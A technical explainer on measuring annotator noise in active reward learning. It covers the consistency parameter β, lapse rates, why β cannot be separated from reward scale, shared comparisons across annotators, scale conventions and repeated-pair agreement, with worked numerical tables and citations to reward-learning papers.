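# Calibration questions for estimating annotator noise in active reward learning

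## What an annotator's consistency parameter is and why an active learner needs it

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning that infers a reward function from human judgements. The reward function gives higher scores to better behaviour, and the system is then trained to score highly. This approach suits tasks such as doing a backflip, tidying a table or writing a helpful reply, where people can recognise a good result but cannot write down a rule for it. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to shape the behaviour of large language models.

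Reward learning usually relies on pairwise comparisons, in which a person, called an annotator, sees two options and picks the better one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) set the pattern for much later work. Contractors compared pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, taking three to five seconds per pair on average, and a neural network learned to assign rewards that predicted their choices. For a group of simulated robot tasks, training used 700 human answers per task.

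Human answers are the expensive part of reward learning, so an active learner uses the answers it already has to choose the next comparison, looking for the one likely to teach it most about the reward. How much a comparison can teach depends partly on the annotator. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan et al., 2019) gives the example of a household robot learning how fast to reach for a plate, with every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second equally plausible. Halving the range produces the question "4.9 or 5.1?". A correct answer would eliminate half the possibilities, but nobody can tell the two speeds apart, so the answer is close to random. To predict this, the robot needs an estimate of how small a difference its user can reliably act on, which the consistency parameter, β, provides.

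### The comparison model, with and without lapses

Let Δ be the reward gap, the true reward of option i minus that of option j. The standard model puts the probability that an annotator chooses i at

P(i over j) = σ(βΔ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. At β = 0 the annotator picks at random, and as β grows the annotator chooses the higher-reward option more often. Without β, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952 to rank items from paired contests. Many papers call β the rationality coefficient, and some use its inverse, the temperature. Only the product βΔ, the scaled gap, enters the formula, so an annotator with β = 2 facing a gap of 0.5 behaves like one with β = 1 facing a gap of 1.

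The model has one implausible feature: errors all but disappear once the gap is large. Real people misread the question or click the wrong button however obvious the answer is. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10 percent chance that the contractor answers at random, on the ground that human error does not fall to zero as the difference in reward becomes extreme. With a lapse rate λ, the share of answers given at random, the formula becomes

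P(i over j) = λ/2 + (1 − λ)σ(βΔ).

The first term is λ/2 because a random answer is i half the time. The table gives the chance of picking the better option under each version.

| Scaled gap | No lapses | Lapse rate of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 61% |
| 1 | 73% | 71% |
| 2 | 88% | 84% |
| 4 | 98% | 93% |
| 8 | over 99.9% | 95% |

When the gap widens, errors from limited consistency shrink roughly as e^(−βΔ), from 38 percent at a scaled gap of 0.5 to under 2 percent at 4. Lapses have little effect on close comparisons, but they keep the error rate from falling below λ/2 however wide the gap. At a scaled gap of 8, virtually every mistake is a lapse.

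Crowd-BT, an older model of crowdworkers that Chen and colleagues published in 2013, produces the same curve. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) explains that each worker in this model gives the Bradley–Terry answer with some probability η and the reverse of it otherwise. Substituting η = 1 − λ/2 turns that into the lapse formula with β fixed at 1. A Crowd-BT "competence" of 0.95 is therefore a lapse rate of 10 percent, and it does not measure β. Someone comparing two papers' estimates of annotator quality has to check which quantity each paper fitted.

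Annotators differ. Shejole and colleagues attribute the variation among crowdworkers to limited knowledge of the subject, too little time or effort, and spamming for pay. In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) found that the steepness of the choice curve, which β measures, varied sixfold across people in a dataset of perceptual comparisons. The factor of six may not carry over to judging which of two chatbot replies is better, since that is a different task.

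### What β does inside an active learner

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) separates β's role in how an active learner interprets an answer from its role in which question the learner selects.

The consistency parameter β determines how much weight a learner should give an annotator's answer. Suppose the learner thinks i is equally likely to be better than j by one unit of reward or worse by one unit, and an annotator then picks i. If the annotator never lapses, the odds that i is better move from 1:1 to e^β:1, which is about 7.4:1 for β = 2 and 1.6:1 for β = 0.5. Successive answers multiply the odds, so one answer from an annotator with β = 2 exactly balances four opposing answers from annotators with β = 0.5. A learner that assigned β = 1 to all five would put the odds at about 20:1 against i, when they should be 1:1.

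The lapse rate limits how much any single answer can shift the odds. In the lapse-free model, an answer on a comparison with a scaled gap of 8 shifts the odds by nearly 3,000 to 1, so one misclick can outweigh a long run of sensible answers. With a lapse rate of 10 percent, the shift can never exceed 19 to 1.

Fisher information puts the same idea in terms of precision. It measures how sharply the probability of an answer responds to a change in a parameter, and its inverse bounds the variance of any unbiased estimate. For a two-way answer with probability p, it equals the square of p's slope in that parameter divided by p(1 − p). The slope of σ(βΔ) with respect to Δ is βp(1 − p), so one answer carries β²p(1 − p) units of information about the gap. Take a true gap of 1. An annotator with β = 1 provides 0.197 units per answer and one with β = 0.5 provides 0.059. Estimating the gap to within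 a standard error of 0.5 takes 4 units in all, which means about 20 independent answers from the first person or about 68 from the second. For small gaps the dependence is close to a pure square. Xing derives that telling a gap of +δ from one of −δ takes on the order of 1/(β²δ²) answers, so halving β quadruples the bill. (Xing attaches β to the question rather than the person, but the arithmetic is the same.)

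The second role concerns answers that nobody has given yet. Expected information gain is the average reduction in uncertainty about the reward, in bits, that an answer will bring. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) showed in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* that it equals the difference between two entropies, which are measures of uncertainty. The first is the learner's uncertainty about what the annotator will answer. The second is the uncertainty about the answer that would remain if the learner knew the reward exactly, averaged over the rewards it still considers possible. A good question has a high first entropy and a low second one. When the two options are identical, both entropies are one bit, so the gain is zero.

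The calculation below assumes that the learner has narrowed the reward down to two equally likely candidates and can ask for one of two comparisons, and that the annotator never lapses.

| Comparison | Gap under candidate 1 | Gap under candidate 2 | Gain if β = 1 | Gain if β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | −1 | 0.16 bits | 0.47 bits |
| B | +5 | 0 | 0.29 bits | 0.31 bits |

For comparison A with β = 2, the learner starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about which option the annotator will pick. Whichever candidate is true, the annotator picks the better option 88 percent of the time, and an 88/12 split has an entropy of 0.53 bits, so the expected information gain is 0.47 bits. At β = 1 the accuracy drops to 73 percent and most of the gain disappears. The gain from comparison B hardly changes with β, because under candidate 2 the options are tied and even a consistent annotator picks at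 random. B is therefore the better question for the noisier annotator and A for the steadier one. A learner with the wrong β can misread the answers and also ask the wrong questions.

### Why one fixed β became the default

Most systems nevertheless gave every annotator the same β, usually implicitly. Christiano and colleagues fitted the formula without β and applied the same 10 percent lapse rate to every contractor. Their rule for choosing comparisons also ignored the annotator. They trained several reward networks and asked about the pairs on which the networks' predictions varied most. This method, which they called a crude approximation, made results worse on some tasks. Bıyık and colleagues used expected information gain instead, but their choice model also lacked β. Ghosal and colleagues found that earlier work often either omitted β, which amounts to setting it to 1, or fixed it at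 a heuristic value for every type of feedback.

A single β for all the answers only stretches or shrinks the reward scale, which is arbitrary, so there were decent reasons to fix its value. Houlsby and colleagues make this argument when they fix the noise level in their preference model "w.l.o.g." (without loss of generality) by rescaling the function they are learning. The argument holds for one annotator if the reward scale is free to adjust. It fails when a dataset pools several people with different β, because no single rescaling of the reward suits them all.

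Measuring β also takes extra effort. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that the coefficient is not identifiable without a calibration reward, meaning a reward function the researcher already knows. Ghosal and colleagues estimated β by asking people to answer as if they held such a reward, and concede that they chose this method because it was simple, not because it was practical. In their user study, the seven participants answered comparisons almost optimally, so a fitted β did no better than the default β = 1. Fitting β did help with demonstrations, which the researchers had made hard to give, and with active selection between demonstrations and comparisons. Seven people in a grid-world game are thin evidence either way. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, uses the plain model but warns that ignoring how irrational a teacher is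 could lead to poor inference.

By 2026, reviews commonly covered annotator-specific β, though using it was not yet standard practice. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey written for statisticians, point out that the plain model assumes all annotators share one preference mechanism, and they present a separate β for each annotator as a common way to relax this. The active learner then chooses both a comparison and the annotator to judge it. They caution that a single β per person may be too coarse, since the same annotator can be reliable on some kinds of prompt and much less so on others, and they cite newer models in which β varies with the type of context or with facts about the annotator. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) similarly criticizes earlier work for tying β to the overall scenario and ignoring the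 particular responses being compared. However, Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, still define the basic model without β and list differences between annotators among the ways real data violate it.

Papers define β differently. Raheja and Pochhi use it for the strength of a penalty that keeps a language model close to its starting point, while *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) uses it for the reward weights divided by the temperature. Shejole and colleagues let β run from −1 to 1, with negative values for workers who answer against the true reward, whereas in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) it starts at 0 and has no upper limit. A reported β of 0.8 therefore means little unless the reader knows the convention and the unit of reward.

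### Why answers about the reward reveal little about the annotator

An active learner can estimate β partly from the comparison data, but the comparisons it favors are badly suited to this. In comparison A, the gap is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Averaged over the two cases, the predicted chance that the annotator picks the first option is one half for every value of β, whether the annotator is a careful expert or clicks at random. One answer alone therefore doesn't change the learner's estimate of β, however much it reveals about the reward. Several answers that constrain the same reward can together provide evidence about β, but that evidence is only as good as the reward estimate it relies on.

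Knowing the gap would fix part of this. One answer then provides Δ²p(1 − p) units of information about β, by the same calculation as before with Δ and β exchanged. For an annotator with β = 1, that is 0.42 units at a gap of 2, 0.059 at a gap of 0.5, and zero at a tie, so it takes about seven answers at a gap of 0.5 to provide as much information as one at a gap of 2.

Lapses are even harder to detect, because they stand out in comparisons with nearly certain outcomes. Liu and colleagues note that these comparisons contribute little information about the reward, so an efficient learner avoids them. At a scaled gap of 0.5, a lapse rate of 10 percent lowers accuracy from 62 to 61 percent. Even if the scaled gap were known, that difference would reach two standard errors only after more than 6,000 answers.

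To learn about the annotator, the learner generally has to ask calibration questions, which are questions asked mainly for that purpose. Many crowdsourcing platforms already test their workers on questions with known answers. Shejole and colleagues object that many tasks have no such questions, and that making workers answer them is inefficient and costly.

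## What comparisons can and cannot reveal about noise

Answers depend only on the product of β and the reward gap Δ, and a learner usually knows neither, so the two are hard to separate. Doubling every reward and halving every β leaves the probability of every possible set of answers unchanged, so a learner cannot distinguish the two cases from the answers alone.

### One annotator and one pair

With two unknowns, Fisher information becomes a 2×2 matrix. Its diagonal entries are the information about β for a learner that knows the gap and the information about the gap for a learner that knows β. Its off-diagonal entries measure how far the effects of β and Δ on the answer overlap. For a single answer the matrix is:

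| | β | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| **β** | p(1 − p)Δ² | p(1 − p)βΔ |
| **Δ** | p(1 − p)βΔ | p(1 − p)β² |

The determinant is p²(1 − p)²(Δ²β² − (βΔ)²), which is zero for all values of β and Δ. The matrix therefore has no inverse and gives no finite bound on the variance of an estimate of β or Δ. Asking about the same pair n times multiplies every entry by n, so the determinant is still zero.

Repeating a comparison gives a more precise estimate of the scaled gap βΔ. For an annotator who chooses i 73 percent of the time, the standard error is 0.23 after 100 answers and 0.023 after 10,000. But however many answers are collected, β = 1 and β = 50 explain them equally well if Δ is 50 times smaller in the second case.

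A prior can hide the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose a Bayesian learner starts with independent normal beliefs about log β and log Δ, both centred on zero and equally wide. Endlessly repeating the same comparison reveals the product βΔ exactly, but the learner's standard deviation for log β never falls below about 71 percent of its original value. If the product is 4, the learner settles on β = 2 and Δ = 2 because of its prior, whether the truth is a careful annotator facing a small gap (β = 4, Δ = 1) or a sloppy one facing a large gap (β = 1, Δ = 4). Xing makes the same point about a wider class of models, in which neither a prior, a larger reward network nor more passively collected answers can recover the reward, because the data fit many explanations equally well.

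Asking a single annotator about more pairs doesn't separate β from the scale of the rewards. Ten options have nine independent reward differences, and β is a tenth unknown, but the annotator's answers determine only the nine differences scaled by β. Each further option adds one unknown and one scaled difference. The Thurstone model, another standard choice model, uses a normal curve instead of a logistic one, but it has the same ambiguity because it also divides the reward difference by a noise scale.

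Other parameters can produce singular matrices in the same way. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) studies language models that compare the outputs of other models, and examines when an analyst can separate a judge's bias towards some feature of the outputs from the quality of those outputs. In one design the information matrix had 32 columns but a rank of only 30. One missing dimension was harmless, since adding a constant to every score never changes a comparison. The other was missing because the design could not separate bias from quality. A different design had a rank of 16 out of 17, with only the harmless dimension missing. Changing which comparisons the judge saw made it possible to separate bias from quality, which extra answers under the old design could not have done.

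### What a second annotator adds

For β and Δ, the corresponding design change is to give the same pairs to several annotators. Under the lapse-free model, the log-odds of annotator a's answer on pair m, ln(p/(1 − p)), equal β_a × Δ_m. A table of these log-odds, with annotators as rows and pairs as columns, therefore has rank one, so any row equals any other row multiplied by the ratio of the two annotators' β.

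Suppose annotator 1 picks the better option 88 percent of the time on pair 1 and 73 percent on pair 2, while annotator 2 does so 73 and 62 percent of the time.

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Log-odds, pair 1 | Log-odds, pair 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 88% | 73% | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Annotator 2 | 73% | 62% | 1.0 | 0.5 |

On both pairs, annotator 1's log-odds are twice annotator 2's, so β₁/β₂ = 2. For both annotators, the log-odds on pair 1 are twice those on pair 2, so the gap of pair 1 is twice the gap of pair 2. Neither conclusion requires knowing any reward. The information matrix for the four unknowns (two β and two gaps) has rank 3, and the only remaining ambiguity is that multiplying both β by a constant and dividing both gaps by the same constant leaves the log-odds unchanged.

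One shared pair would have been enough to find the ratio. The second pair adds a check, because both pairs should give the same ratio. In general, A annotators who all answer the same M pairs produce A × M log-odds, which the model fits with A + M − 1 free parameters. Five annotators and ten pairs give 50 log-odds and 14 free parameters, leaving 36 degrees of freedom for testing the model. With only one annotator or one pair, no degrees of freedom remain for this test.

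The percentages in the table are true choice rates, which nobody observes. If each annotator gave 100 independent answers for each pair, the estimated ratio would be 2 with a standard error of about 0.5.

### Freedman and colleagues' estimator

Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2026), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, turn the single shared pair into a formula. They treat annotators as "teachers" who share one reward function and differ in β, and they want β in order to decide which teacher to ask. Their Theorem 6.1 takes two items, i and j, where i is the worse one, and lets P be the probability that a given annotator picks i. The estimate is

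β̂ = ln(1/P − 1).

This is the annotator's log-odds of choosing correctly, so β̂ is β times the gap of that pair. Under the theorem, dividing by the gap to obtain β is possible only if the gap is known. If it is unknown, the estimates for different annotators still all contain the same unknown factor, as long as everyone answered the same pair. In the example above, annotator 1 errs on pair 1 with probability 0.12 and gets β̂ = 2.0, while annotator 2 errs with probability 0.27 and gets β̂ = 1.0.

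Freedman and colleagues tested the procedure on two simulated annotators with true β values of 0.01 and 1.0. They ran a policy that acted at random for 1,000 steps, computed both estimates, and rescaled them so that the larger equalled 1. The mean squared error over 100 simulations was 0.061, which they describe as accurate. Its square root, about 0.25, is small compared with the gap between 0.01 and 1 but 25 times the smaller value. The result therefore supports using the formula to tell a near-random annotator from a fairly consistent one, but gives little reason to trust it when one β is only twice the other. The simulated annotators also followed the choice model exactly, which real people may not.

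The estimator requires a shared pair of items with different rewards. On a tie, every annotator chooses i half the time, every β̂ is zero, and the ratio of two estimates is 0/0. Near a tie, the ratio divides one small noisy number by another. The analyst must also know which item is worse, since P refers to that item.

Small samples can also make β̂ infinite or negative. An annotator with β = 2 facing a gap of 1 will answer ten repeats without an error about 28 percent of the time, which makes the estimate of P zero and β̂ infinite. With β = 0.5, the same ten repeats produce more wrong answers than right ones about 13 percent of the time, which makes β̂ negative. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model has a similar weakness. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains that a maximum-likelihood fit gives an infinite score to an option that wins all its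 comparisons, even if the model is identifiable. A penalty on extreme values, or a prior, keeps the estimates finite.

### How much the annotators must overlap

Annotators need not all answer the same pair. In *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) consider a panel of language-model judges in which any judge may receive any pair. They prove that if at least two items have different scores, the judges' answers determine the items' scores up to a shift and a common scale, and the judges' β up to the inverse of that scale.

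Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, require less overlap. Their theorem assumes that the comparisons link all the options into one connected network, and that the annotators form a connected chain in which each link is a shared comparison with a nonzero reward gap. If two sets of parameters predict the same answers, then for each annotator the reward gaps in one set must be a fixed multiple of the gaps in the other. Two annotators linked by a shared comparison must have the same multiple, so the multiple is the same for all annotators. Annotators 1 and 3 can therefore be put on one scale through annotator 2 even if they have no comparison in common.

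These conditions are sufficient, but a shared pair is not necessary. Suppose annotator 1 prefers A to B 73 percent of the time and B to C 73 percent of the time, while annotator 2 sees only A and C and picks A 73 percent of the time. Rewards add up along the chain, so annotator 1's scaled gap between A and C is 2 and annotator 2's is 1, which again gives a ratio of 2. If annotator 1 had compared only A with B, and annotator 2 only B with C, the comparisons would still connect all three options, but the ratio would be unknown because a change in the gap between B and C could offset any change in annotator 2's β. Identifying the ratio requires a closed loop of comparisons to which both people contribute a nonzero gap, and a shared pair is the shortest such loop.

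When the network of comparisons falls into separate pieces, each piece has its own scale. If annotator 1 judges only poems and annotator 2 only computer code, and both choose the better item 73 percent of the time, they may be equally consistent, or one may be more consistent but judging items that are closer in quality. *ResponseRank* (2025) likewise notes that a reward model trained on comparisons can rank items against each other only when similar comparisons in its training data connect them.

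An active learner that gives each new pair to one annotator rarely creates shared comparisons, so the designer has to schedule them. In their robot experiments, Hosseini and colleagues gave each annotator a separate set of pairs and relied on a common neural network to connect the sets, since fitting one person's answers also changes the predicted rewards for everyone else's options. They call this an optimisation mechanism, not an identifiability result.

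### Choosing a scale

Once the ratios are known, a convention must still set the scale, and different conventions give different values of β for identical answers. The next table applies several conventions to the two annotators above. The predicted percentages are the same in every row.

| Convention | β₁ | β₂ | Gaps of pairs 1 and 2 | Meaning of β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised reward: the widest gap in the set is 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 and 0.5 | Log-odds on the widest comparison |
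| Reference annotator: annotator 1 has β = 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 and 1 | Consistency as a multiple of annotator 1's |
| Reference panel: geometric mean of β is 1 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 1.41 and 0.71 | Consistency relative to the panel |
| Anchor: pair 2 has a stated gap of 10 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 20 and 10 | Log-odds per unit of the anchor's scale |

Normalising the reward makes β depend on the set of options. Suppose an annotator's scaled gap between the best and worst options is 4, so that β = 4 when the range of rewards is set to 1. If the researcher adds a terrible option, with a scaled gap of 10 from the best, β becomes 10 even though the annotator has not changed. Setting the standard deviation of the rewards to 1 has a similar but milder effect. A β on a normalised scale should therefore come with a description of the options used.

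Under a reference convention, β only measures an annotator relative to the reference. This is useful for deciding whose answers deserve more weight, but any error in measuring the reference person carries over to everyone else. Xu and colleagues use the whole panel as the reference by requiring the logarithms of all β to sum to zero, so each person's β depends on who else is on the panel. For example, three annotators with β of 4, 2 and 1 before normalization receive 2, 1 and 0.5. If a fourth, near-random annotator with a β of 0.01 before normalization joins, the first three values become 7.5, 3.8 and 1.9. Hosseini and colleagues instead set the largest β to 1, so a new annotator changes the others' values only if the newcomer has the highest β on the panel.

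An anchor comparison has a gap that is known or stated in advance. Ghosal and colleagues get such gaps from the known reward function they used for calibration. In a less obvious example, Freedman and colleagues use a symptom survey, an antigen test and a laboratory RT-PCR test for COVID-19 as the "teachers". They treat each test's published sensitivity as the probability that it ranks a healthy patient above an infected one, and set the gap between the two patients to the full range of the utility scale. A test that ranks the patients correctly 80 percent of the time has log-odds of 1.39, so β would be 0.139 with a range of 10 and 1.39 with a range of 1.

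Of these conventions, only an anchor keeps its meaning when the annotators and the other options change. But it assumes that annotators perceive the gap as stated. If someone sees a nominal gap of 10 as trivial, that misperception distorts the estimate of their β.

### An annotator on their own

With one annotator and no anchor, there is no ratio to compute, so the reported β is set by a choice of reward scale, even if the researcher did not notice making it. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) accordingly defines two models of a person's priorities as indistinguishable if their predicted responses differ only by an inverse temperature. Ghosal and colleagues suggest that a researcher who does not know the reward could fit β by averaging over possible rewards. For a single annotator, the spread of those rewards would set the scale.

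Comparisons can't separate β from the scale of the reward, but often this doesn't matter. The ranking of the options, the predicted answers and the expected information gain of each question all depend on the reward gaps multiplied by β, provided that the learner's beliefs about the reward are rescaled along with β. A robot that chooses the option with the highest reward behaves the same way under any positive scale.

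The unit of reward matters when another quantity has a fixed unit. Freedman and colleagues' system subtracts a penalty for each question from the utility it is trying to maximize, so doubling the reward scale halves the penalty relative to the reward. RLHF systems commonly subtract a penalty for straying from the starting model, so changing the reward scale also changes the balance between reward and penalty. The unit also matters when a researcher uses a β fitted on one task in another, or combines comparisons with a second kind of feedback. It does not matter when checking whether one person became less careful between Monday and Friday, because the analyst can treat the two sessions as two annotators and use shared comparisons to find the ratio of their β values.

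### Annotators who answer backwards

The scale factor can also be negative. Reversing the sign of every reward and every β leaves each product unchanged, so comparisons cannot distinguish annotators who follow the true reward from annotators who choose against its opposite. If annotator 1 prefers i 73 percent of the time and annotator 2 prefers it 27 percent of the time, their log-odds are about +1 and −1, and the ratio of their β values is −1. One of them is therefore answering backwards, but their answers alone are not enough to tell which.

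Xu and colleagues remove the ambiguity by requiring β to be positive, which assumes that no annotator consistently chooses the worse option. This is reasonable for people who understood the instructions. But if the only annotator misread the question and always chose the worse option, the learner will fit, with high confidence, a reward that ranks the options in reverse.

Hosseini and colleagues allow negative β and let the majority decide the direction. Their method starts with all predicted rewards at zero and equal trust in every annotator, so the first update works roughly like an equal vote. They compared it with a version that starts from large random rewards. Over 200 simulated runs for each mix of annotators, the share of runs that ended with the correct direction was as follows.

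| Simulated annotators | Rewards start at zero | Large random start |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 answering at random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

With ten annotators, starting at zero gave the right direction in about 99 percent of runs whenever reliable annotators outnumbered reversed ones. When they did not, it produced the reversed reward, as the table's last row shows. Starting at zero makes the result follow the majority, right or wrong, while a random start often lets the initial rewards determine it.

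A gold question, whose better option is known beforehand, determines the sign of an annotator's β without a vote. An annotator who usually picks the worse option has a negative β, and shared comparisons then fix the signs for the other annotators. A gold question doesn't fix the scale, because the reward gap between its options is unknown. An anchor fixes both the sign and the scale. Hosseini and colleagues suggest extending their method with external anchors.

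### When the model's other assumptions fail

The rank-one argument also assumes that all annotators share one reward, that each person's β is the same on every question, and that nobody lapses.

Suppose two annotators both have β = 1 but want different things. Two pairs have reward gaps of 2 and 1 for annotator 1, but 1 and 2 for annotator 2. Annotator 1 then looks twice as consistent as annotator 2 on the first pair and half as consistent on the second. The contradiction is visible with two pairs, but an estimator that uses only one shared pair would report a difference in noise that doesn't exist. Xu and colleagues caution that a judge's fitted β measures sensitivity to the ranking that the whole panel implies, not objective correctness. An expert would look like a poor annotator on a panel whose other members share a misconception.

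If β can vary between questions, what can be recovered depends on how it varies. When a badly worded question lowers everyone's β by the same factor, the log-odds table still has rank one and the ratios between annotators' β values can be recovered, but the estimated reward gap for that question is too small. For a single annotator whose β may take any positive value on each pair, only the order of the rewards can be recovered. Xing shows that any rewards in the same order fit, because β for each pair can be set to the log-odds divided by the reward gap. If A beats B with log-odds of 2 and B beats C with log-odds of 1, rewards of 3, 1 and 0 fit with β = 1 throughout, but rewards of 2, 1 and 0 also fit with β = 2 on the first pair and β = 1 on the second. Xing's model also allows a default lean towards one option that is unrelated to its reward. If that lean can vary freely too, even the order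 cannot be recovered.

Lapses distort the ratios because they cap the log-odds. Suppose two annotators have β = 1, but one never lapses and the other lapses 10 percent of the time. At a gap of 4 they pick the better option 98 and 93 percent of the time, so their log-odds are 4.0 and 2.6, and the first appears to be 1.5 times as consistent. At a gap of 0.5 the apparent ratio is only 1.1. Comparisons on a single pair cannot separate the two kinds of noise, because an accuracy of 84 percent fits both a scaled gap of 2 with 10 percent lapses and a scaled gap of 1.7 with none. Separating them requires questions with very different gaps, including some very easy ones.

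## Asking the same annotator the same comparison again

Repeating a comparison can measure an annotator's noise even if nobody knows which option is better. If someone prefers i on Monday and j on Thursday, either one answer was a mistake by their own standards or their preference changed. Researchers in visual perception have used this idea since the 1980s. In their double-pass method, people judge the same faint images twice, and the researcher counts how often the two answers match.

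### From agreement to accuracy

Let p be the probability that the annotator picks the better option of a pair, and suppose the two answers are independent. Both are right with probability p² and both are wrong with probability (1 − p)², so the chance that they agree is

c = p² + (1 − p)².

Solving for p gives

p = (1 + √(2c − 1))/2.

The equation has a second solution, with a minus sign before the root, which describes an annotator who usually picks the worse option. Someone who always picks the worse option agrees with themselves perfectly, so repeats measure the size of the scaled gap but not its sign. Determining the sign requires a gold question.

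Suppose an annotator gives the same answer twice on 40 of 50 repeated pairs, and all the pairs have the same gap. Agreement c is 80 percent, so √(2c − 1) = √0.6 = 0.77 and p is 0.89, which corresponds to a scaled gap of 2.1. The 95 percent confidence interval for c runs from 67 to 89 percent. This gives a range of 0.79 to 0.94 for p and 1.3 to 2.8 for the scaled gap, so fifty repeats leave β uncertain by about a factor of two. In small samples, agreement can also fall below one half. The square root is then undefined, and the best estimate is p = 0.5.

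The formula requires that the two answers be independent and that the annotator's preference not change between them. *Testing the Generalizability of the Priority Heuristic to Two-Stage Decision Making Tasks* lists the same two assumptions for the true-and-error model, which psychologists use to separate a person's real preferences from errors. The first assumption fails if the annotator remembers their earlier answer, and the second fails if they learn something or change their mind before answering again.

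### Which pairs to repeat

Under the lapse-free model, agreement is c = 1/2 + tanh²(x/2)/2, where x is the scaled gap and tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. For small x this is about 1/2 + x²/8. Because x is squared, agreement barely changes near a tie, so a careful annotator and a careless one look almost equally inconsistent there.

| Reward gap | Agreement if β = 1 | Agreement if β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
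| 0.5 | 53% | 51% |
| 1 | 61% | 53% |
| 2 | 79% | 61% |
| 4 | 96% | 79% |
| 8 | over 99.9% | 96% |

Telling these two people apart by two standard errors would take about 4,000 repeated pairs from each at a gap of 0.5, and about 50 at a gap of 2. Once an active learner has settled the pairs with wide gaps, the pairs it is still unsure about are mostly close, and repeating those gives little information about β.

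One problem with repeats is that they do not use the correct answer. At a scaled gap of 0.5, two showings of the same comparison give only 11 percent as much information about the gap as two answers that the analyst can mark right or wrong. This rises to 73 percent at a gap of 2 and 96 percent at 4, where the annotator's more frequent choice is nearly always the better option anyway.

People's agreement with themselves does fall this steeply with difficulty. Diependaele, Brysbaert and Neri (2012), in *How Noisy is Lexical Decision?*, analysed an experiment in which 39 people decided whether strings of letters were Dutch words. Each participant repeated a block of 500 strings, in most cases several weeks and over 20,000 decisions later. They gave the same answer both times for 90 percent of the non-words and 76 percent of the words. For the rarest words, agreement was close to 50 percent,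 so a test using only those words would have made all 39 participants look as if they were guessing.

Most repeats should therefore have scaled gaps of roughly 2 to 4, estimated from the current reward estimate or from other annotators' answers. A few should have much wider gaps to expose lapses. With a 10 percent lapse rate, agreement cannot exceed 90.5 percent, even on the most obvious pairs.

The analyst should also choose which pairs to repeat before seeing the annotator's first answers, because repeating the surprising ones can make the annotator look less consistent than they are. Suppose an annotator picks the better option 88 percent of the time. If the analyst repeats only pairs where the annotator picked the worse option, the annotator will give the same answer again just 12 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for randomly chosen pairs.

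### Why average agreement cannot be inverted

Any real set of repeats mixes pairs with different gaps, and putting the average agreement into the formula gives the wrong accuracy. Suppose the annotator picks at random on half the pairs, which are very close, and never errs on the other half, which are clear. Agreement is 50 percent on the close pairs and 100 percent on the clear ones, or 75 percent overall. The formula then gives an accuracy of about 85 percent, but the annotator's real accuracy is 75 percent.

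Average agreement gives a range for how well any model could predict a person's answers. According to *The Elementary Operations of Human Vision Are Not Reducible to Template-Matching*, a study of how people detect faint patterns, if a person gives the same answer both times on a fraction c of repeated comparisons, the best possible model will match between c and (1 + √(2c − 1))/2 of their answers. The lower end applies when every pair is either a coin flip or a certainty, and the upper end when all pairs are equally hard. Diependaele and colleagues found 83 percent agreement overall, so the best possible model of their participants would predict between 83 and 91 percent of the answers.

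Estimates of β go wrong in the same way. Suppose two annotators both have β = 1. One repeats pairs that all have a gap of 2 and agrees with herself 79 percent of the time, so the formula gives a scaled gap of 2. The other repeats pairs whose gaps are half 0 and half 4, which also average 2. He agrees with himself 73 percent of the time, so the formula gives a scaled gap of 1.7 and he looks noisier, although his β is the same.

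Giving every annotator the same repeated pairs removes this artefact. On any given pair, an annotator with a higher β is more likely to repeat their answer, so ranking annotators by agreement puts their β values in the right order, apart from sampling error. Estimating the ratios between those values still requires fitting β and the reward gaps to the individual answers.

### Telling noise from a reward model that fits badly

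Repeating comparisons also helps explain why a reward model predicts an annotator's choices badly, which is useful even when β is not of interest. Either the annotator is noisy or the model has missed something the annotator cares about, and single answers look much the same in both cases. Statisticians solve the same problem in regression by repeating measurements under identical conditions. The scatter among the repeats is called pure error, because no model could remove it, and any error beyond that is lack of fit.

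A reward model that gives the annotator probability p̂ of choosing i also predicts that the annotator will give the same answer on a repeat with probability p̂² + (1 − p̂)². The analyst can compare this prediction with the observed agreement rate. Suppose the model gives its favoured option 70 percent on each of 50 repeated pairs, and the annotator does choose that option 70 percent of the time. The model then predicts 58 percent agreement. If the annotator instead gives the same answer both times on 40 of the 50 pairs, agreement is 22 points higher than predicted, or about three standard errors. The annotator is following some fairly stable rule that the model doesn't capture, such as a liking for short answers. Without the repeats, a joint fit would have treated these choices as noise and underestimated β.

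Agreement well below the prediction suggests that the fitted β is too high, that the annotator changed between showings, or that the position of the options affected the choice.

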